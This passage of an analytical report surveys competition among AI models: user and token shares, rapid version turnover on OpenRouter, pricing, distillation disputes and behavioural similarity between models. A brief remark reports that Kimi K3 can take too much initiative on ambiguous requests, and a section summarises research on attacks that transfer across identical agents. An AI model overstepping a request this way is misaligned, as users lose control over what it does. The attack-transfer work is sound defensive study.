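Growth wasn't steady either. ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, according to CTV News, so it had been growing by about 0.6 percent a week. Gemini grew by about 1.1 percent a week between October and May, when it reached 900 million. After that, both grew by about 0.9 percent a week. Anyone who estimated the fitness gap in the winter would have expected Gemini to keep gaining on ChatGPT.

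Treating the two user counts as shares would give a split of 55 to 45 percent and an effective number of 2.0. Time spent is much more concentrated. When ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said that people spent four times as long in it as in all other AI apps combined, which is 80 percent of the total and gives an effective number of about 1.5. The figure comes from the market leader itself, but it shows that user counts are a poor measure of usage if many people open a second assistant only occasionally.

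### Models called through programming interfaces

Companies that build AI into their products usually call a model through a programming interface and pay by the token. Most public figures on this market come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1 percent of the market. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, and they don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, so buyers across the whole market probably switch less readily than OpenRouter's customers do.

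*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs weekly usage on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 for 358 model versions from 41 developers. Each version is one fixed set of weights, so it matches a variant more closely than a product name does. In the median week, the ten largest versions brought in 88 percent of paid revenue. In a week with that share, the effective number of versions is at most 13, and it may be much lower because the ten versions can divide the 88 percent very unequally.

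In early 2025 a single version, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 83 percent of paid revenue. The effective number was then at most 1.5, which is close to a market monoculture. Anthropic released a successor in late February, and the older version lost three quarters of its share within four weeks. Even at its peak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only 47 percent of the platform's tokens, counting free and less common models.

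Most versions lose share quickly. Zhang and colleagues call a version "frontier" if its capability is in the top tenth when it appears. The typical frontier version loses half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and keeps about 4 percent of it after a year. On average, its share falls by about 7 percent a week, so its fitness is about 0.07 a week below the market average.

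Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found similar turnover. A leading model typically stayed on top for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most used models in December had a fifth of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

A new frontier version appears about every five weeks. Buyers take five and a half weeks to complete half of their response to a change, according to Zhang and colleagues. The next version therefore typically arrives before buyers have finished responding to the last one. This looks like the earlier example in which new agents keep arriving before any of them can take over.

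### Losing share without losing users

Studies of OpenRouter seem to disagree about where a new model's users come from. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) looked at three releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew use away from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no obvious effect on other companies' models. Two new Gemini models gained users quickly, with no obvious fall in rivals' use. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* says later research also found that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of another company's models.

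Zhang and colleagues find that rivals' newer versions account for 84 percent of the share that a frontier version loses in its first year. The developer's own newer versions account for 14 percent, or about a third if buyers treat one developer's versions as close substitutes.

The platform's growth explains most of the disagreement. Fradkin looked at the amount of use, while Zhang and colleagues looked at shares, which the replicator equation describes. Paid revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version could keep most of its revenue and still lose most of its share. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median loss was 8 percent of revenue but more than 90 percent of share.

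Zhang and colleagues also tracked 277 applications, such as coding agents and role-play sites, and found that frontier versions lost share inside them about as fast as on the whole platform. New applications starting out with new models therefore don't fully explain the decline. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most used models within about a week.

### What buyers respond to

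Zhang and colleagues use a version of the logit rule to estimate how strongly buyers respond to capability. An advantage of one standard deviation in benchmark capability multiplies a version's share by about 15. If there were only two versions, the better one would get 94 percent of the market with that advantage, and 57 percent with an advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation. Buyers this sensitive produce a near-monoculture when one version is clearly ahead, but a mixed market when the best versions are close.

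The response also depends on the task. In programming, which makes up about half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, a frontier version loses half its share in nine weeks. In role-play this takes 29 weeks, and in translation the share does not measurably decline in the first year. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model leads in every use, and that role-play and translation rely on models well below the frontier. These differences favour segmentation by task.

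Price has a weaker effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version priced 10 percent lower has about a 7 percent larger share, though the true effect may be bigger if expensive versions have advantages that benchmarks miss. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model as the hosts' prices changed from day to day, and found that a 10 percent price cut raised use by slightly more than 10 percent. In 2025, open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30 percent.

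Developers rarely cut the price of an old version to keep it competitive. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71 percent a year, but almost entirely because new versions offer more for the money. Closed models change their list price in fewer than 5 percent of months. Demirer and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found that the price of the best capability available in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold.

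Most companies also concentrate their own use on one model. Demirer and colleagues found in company records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service that the share of customers using several models in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those customers still sent over 90 percent of their use to one model, so their effective number of models was at most about 1.2. Much of the market's diversity therefore comes from differences between companies. Fradkin found coding and chat applications that used several models, but an application can have many users who each prefer a different one.

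### The shift of 2026

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models from the four companies (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
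| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first year, use of all other models grew about 0.002 a week faster than use of the four companies' closed models. Over the next six months, the gap was 0.065 a week. A forecast based on the first year would have put the four companies' share at about 60 percent in July 2026, but it was 23 percent.

Much of the change came from Chinese models. Lena Park reports on the news site Forkast, citing a CNBC investigation, that their share of business tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025 to a weekly peak of 46 percent by mid-2026. Taboga mentions the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

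Token shares overstate how much business the four companies have lost, because a dollar buys more tokens from cheaper models. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, according to a study that Taboga cites. If the four companies had charged that closed-model price in July 2026 and all other models had cost the open-model price, the four companies' 23 percent of tokens would have brought in about 71 percent of the revenue.

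The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic". *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that a standard concentration index for the inference market, the sum of squared percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of competitors, which rose from 2.2 to 4.8 but was still far below the actual number.

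### Open-weight models and their descendants

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) ranks the makers of open models using OpenRouter's internal records. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, Alibaba's Qwen models 5.6 trillion and Meta's Llama models 4.0 trillion. Among the ten largest makers, DeepSeek had 43 percent of tokens, and the effective number of makers was 4.2.

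Shares changed a lot over the period that average covers. Two DeepSeek models had over half of open-model use in late 2024, but a year later no single model had more than about 25 percent. If the largest share is 25 percent, the effective number is at least 4. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that new models could gain significant use within weeks, and that makers who stopped releasing improved models tended to lose share.

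OpenRouter's records don't cover people who download a model and run it themselves. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, records downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analyses these records from June 2020 onward, after removing duplicates. In one of its rankings, the largest developer, Google, has 6.5 percent of downloads, and the most downloaded model, adetailer, has 2.9 percent. These shares imply an effective number of at least 15 for developers and at least 34 for models.

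Downloads don't measure use, though, because a single download may serve millions of requests or never run. The collection also includes many kinds of models that don't compete with each other, so a model with a low share of downloads may still face little competition for its own task.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines the ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It arranges them in family trees, each starting from a base model and linking every model to the ones people made by modifying it. As in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, the effective number of lineages can be far lower than the effective number of variants.

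The table collects the estimates for which the sources give enough information about shares.

| What is counted | Period | Unit | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer AI apps (OpenAI) | First half of 2026 | Time spent | About 1.5 |
| Versions on OpenRouter (Zhang and colleagues) | Early 2025 peak | Paid revenue | At most 1.5 |
| Versions on OpenRouter (Zhang and colleagues) | Median week, 2024–2026 | Paid revenue | At most 13 |
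| Ten largest makers of open models (Aubakirova and colleagues) | November 2024 to November 2025 | Tokens | 4.2 |
| Open models on OpenRouter (Aubakirova and colleagues) | Late 2025 | Tokens | About 4 or more |
| Developers on Hugging Face (*Economies of Open Intelligence*) | One ranking, data from 2020 onward | Downloads | At least 15 |

### When providers do the selecting

Users can choose only among the variants that providers offer, and providers often make the choice for them. Zhang and colleagues note that consumer products usually make a new model the default when it comes out. Someone who keeps using the same app may therefore change variants several times a year without deciding to.

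Bundling a model into a product people already use can give it users who never looked for one. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) says that AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search, reach more than 2.5 billion people a month. Because the summaries come with Search, this figure is weak evidence of how many people would choose Google's model over a rival.

Business customers also buy the model as just one part of a larger service. Taboga lists the other parts as the software that manages prompts and tools, access to current information, computing capacity, and guarantees about security and support. A rival's model alone can't replace the whole service, which adds to these customers' switching costs.

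Software sometimes makes the selection. Demirer and colleagues explain that OpenRouter can send a request to whichever host of a model is cheapest or fastest, and that customers can name fallback models. As under the logit rule, even a host with no customers can get traffic immediately. If many companies used the same rule to choose between models, a small change in quality or price could make them all switch at once.

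Providers also remove variants. Zhang and colleagues collected the retirement schedules of 141 dated versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and found a median service life of 16 months. The final notice came after a median of 11 months. By then, a typical version had 2.5 percent of its peak revenue share on OpenRouter and had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue there.

Buyers on OpenRouter usually abandon a version long before its provider withdraws it. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet case, most of the old version's share moved even though customers could have kept using it at the same price. The replicator equation predicts a long tail in which a variant's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and retirement ends that tail. The few remaining users may be the ones for whom that version works best.

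A provider can also turn away people who want to use a popular model. Taboga reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its server capacity. A fitness estimate based on subscriber numbers from those weeks would have reflected the company's computing capacity rather than demand for the model.

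### Do rival models act alike?

Usage records can't show whether the surviving models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions, and using the second model to check the first would catch four in five of the first model's errors. If they fail on the same questions, both are wrong on 20 percent, and the check would catch none of the errors. The models' accuracy is the same in both cases, and their market shares could be too.

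Buyers' choices give some indirect evidence that models differ. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a new version takes more share from incumbents of similar capability, as it should if equally capable models were interchangeable. They found no sign of this within applications, though the estimate is imprecise. Kimi K3 also behaves differently from its closest rivals. It wrote about 130 million tokens on a set of benchmarks where the median model wrote 63 million, and Moonshot AI acknowledges that the model can take too much initiative when a request is ambiguous.

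But buyers can see differences in length, speed and style much more easily than they can see shared errors. A company that uses only one model cannot discover that another model would have failed on the same question. Buyers may therefore keep several models in use because of their visible differences, even if the models make the same errors.

#### Shared data

Models can become alike without any user choosing between them. Dalla Riva proves that a language model reaches the lowest possible error in predicting its training text only if it distinguishes every pair of situations that the text does. Companies that train on similar text therefore push their models toward the same distinctions. Pressure to keep a model simple removes the distinctions that improve prediction least, so the models may also lose the same ones. The proof describes the best possible model for a given text, and real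 training may not reach it.

Dalla Riva also cites research on how similar models are internally. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models are converging on a common picture of reality. Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that differences in scale distort the comparison and create much of the apparent overall similarity. The similarity that remains after correcting for scale is local, meaning that models tend to agree on which items are close to each other.

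#### Distillation

Training on a rival's answers can spread behaviour more directly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude. It said that about 3.4 million of these went to Moonshot AI and focused on reasoning, tool use and coding. Taboga, who reports the dispute, notes that Kimi K3 later did best in the same areas. The accusation remains contested, and Moonshot AI has neither confirmed nor denied using such data in K3.

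A copied model may resemble its source more on short questions than on long tasks because, according to Taboga, a long task gives it more chances to depart from the original. If a copy has a 1 percent chance of departing at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of departing at least once in 100 steps. It then faces situations that the original's answers never covered, and it may fail to recover. Providers also hide much of a model's intermediate reasoning, which leaves competitors less to copy.

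#### User selection

Separating changes in models' shares of users from changes in the models themselves can show how much users contribute to similarity. Suppose models A and B give the same answer to 90 percent of questions, C agrees with each of them on 60 percent, and every model answers consistently. If each has a third of users, two randomly chosen users get the same answer 80 percent of the time. If C's users then split equally between A and B, this rises to 95 percent. The whole increase comes from user selection, since the models haven't changed.

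Now suppose that nobody switches, but C's provider retrains it on A's and B's answers until it agrees with each of them 90 percent of the time. Two random users then get the same answer 93 percent of the time. The increase is almost as large, but user selection didn't cause it, and the effective number of variants is still 3. Users might still have had an indirect effect if their feedback influenced the retraining. These two histories can't be distinguished from usage data alone. Distinguishing them requires repeated tests of the same models on the same questions, together with each model's share of usage.

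Selection for capability makes models more alike on questions with one right answer, because accurate models must agree on most of them. It does not push models to make the same mistakes when they are wrong, or to respond alike to requests with many good answers.

### What happens when agents are copies

Two papers from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference start with populations of similar agents and study what can go wrong. Neither addresses whether user choice produces this behavioural monoculture.

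*The Clone Game* considers agents that share prompts, objectives, training methods or software for controlling tools. It shows that a population can achieve the highest possible welfare, with no agent able to gain by acting differently, and still be as vulnerable as possible to attack. For example, a thousand booking agents may all use the best travel site in the same way. None would gain by changing, but an attack that works on one of them will work on the rest.

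The paper measures this with "collision", which equals the expected rate at which an attack on one agent's behaviour transfers to others. If an attack works only on agents that behave the same way, collision is the sum of the squared shares of the different behaviours, and its reciprocal is the effective number of behaviours. In six simple games, agents that learned by the exponential form of multiplicative weights had an average collision of 0.569, or about 1.8 effective behaviours.

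A modified learning rule that rewards agents for rare behaviour reduced collision to 0.430, or about 2.3 effective behaviours. Attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time instead of 61, and the agents kept 94 percent of their welfare. Like crowding, the reward makes a behaviour less appealing as it spreads. In a market, someone would have to provide this reward. A user who chooses an unusual agent gets a slightly worse result, while much of the added security goes to other people.

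*The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, studies agents that do better when they act differently. Suppose two delivery agents choose between two roads every morning, and each earns 1 point if they take different roads and 0 if they take the same one. If they start out identical and learn from the same expected results, one is always as likely as the other to take a given road. They end up choosing at random and take the same road half the time. Two agents that differ enough can learn to take one road each, which doubles their average earnings.

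The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of agents that check each other's drafts, where two separate populations specialised but a single one stayed mixed. Identical learners behave like a single population even when they have different owners. Karuturi and colleagues prove that any such mix is unstable once the agents differ, but they also find that agents stay in the mix if their differences fall below a threshold. Small changes to a prompt may therefore not be enough to move them out of it.

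The proof applies to agents that keep adjusting their parameters while they interact, which deployed models with frozen weights don't do. But Karuturi and colleagues also observed significant losses among language models that repeatedly played Hawk-Dove, a game in which two players do badly if both are aggressive. Companies that all use the same model to negotiate could have similar losses even if each chose the best model available.
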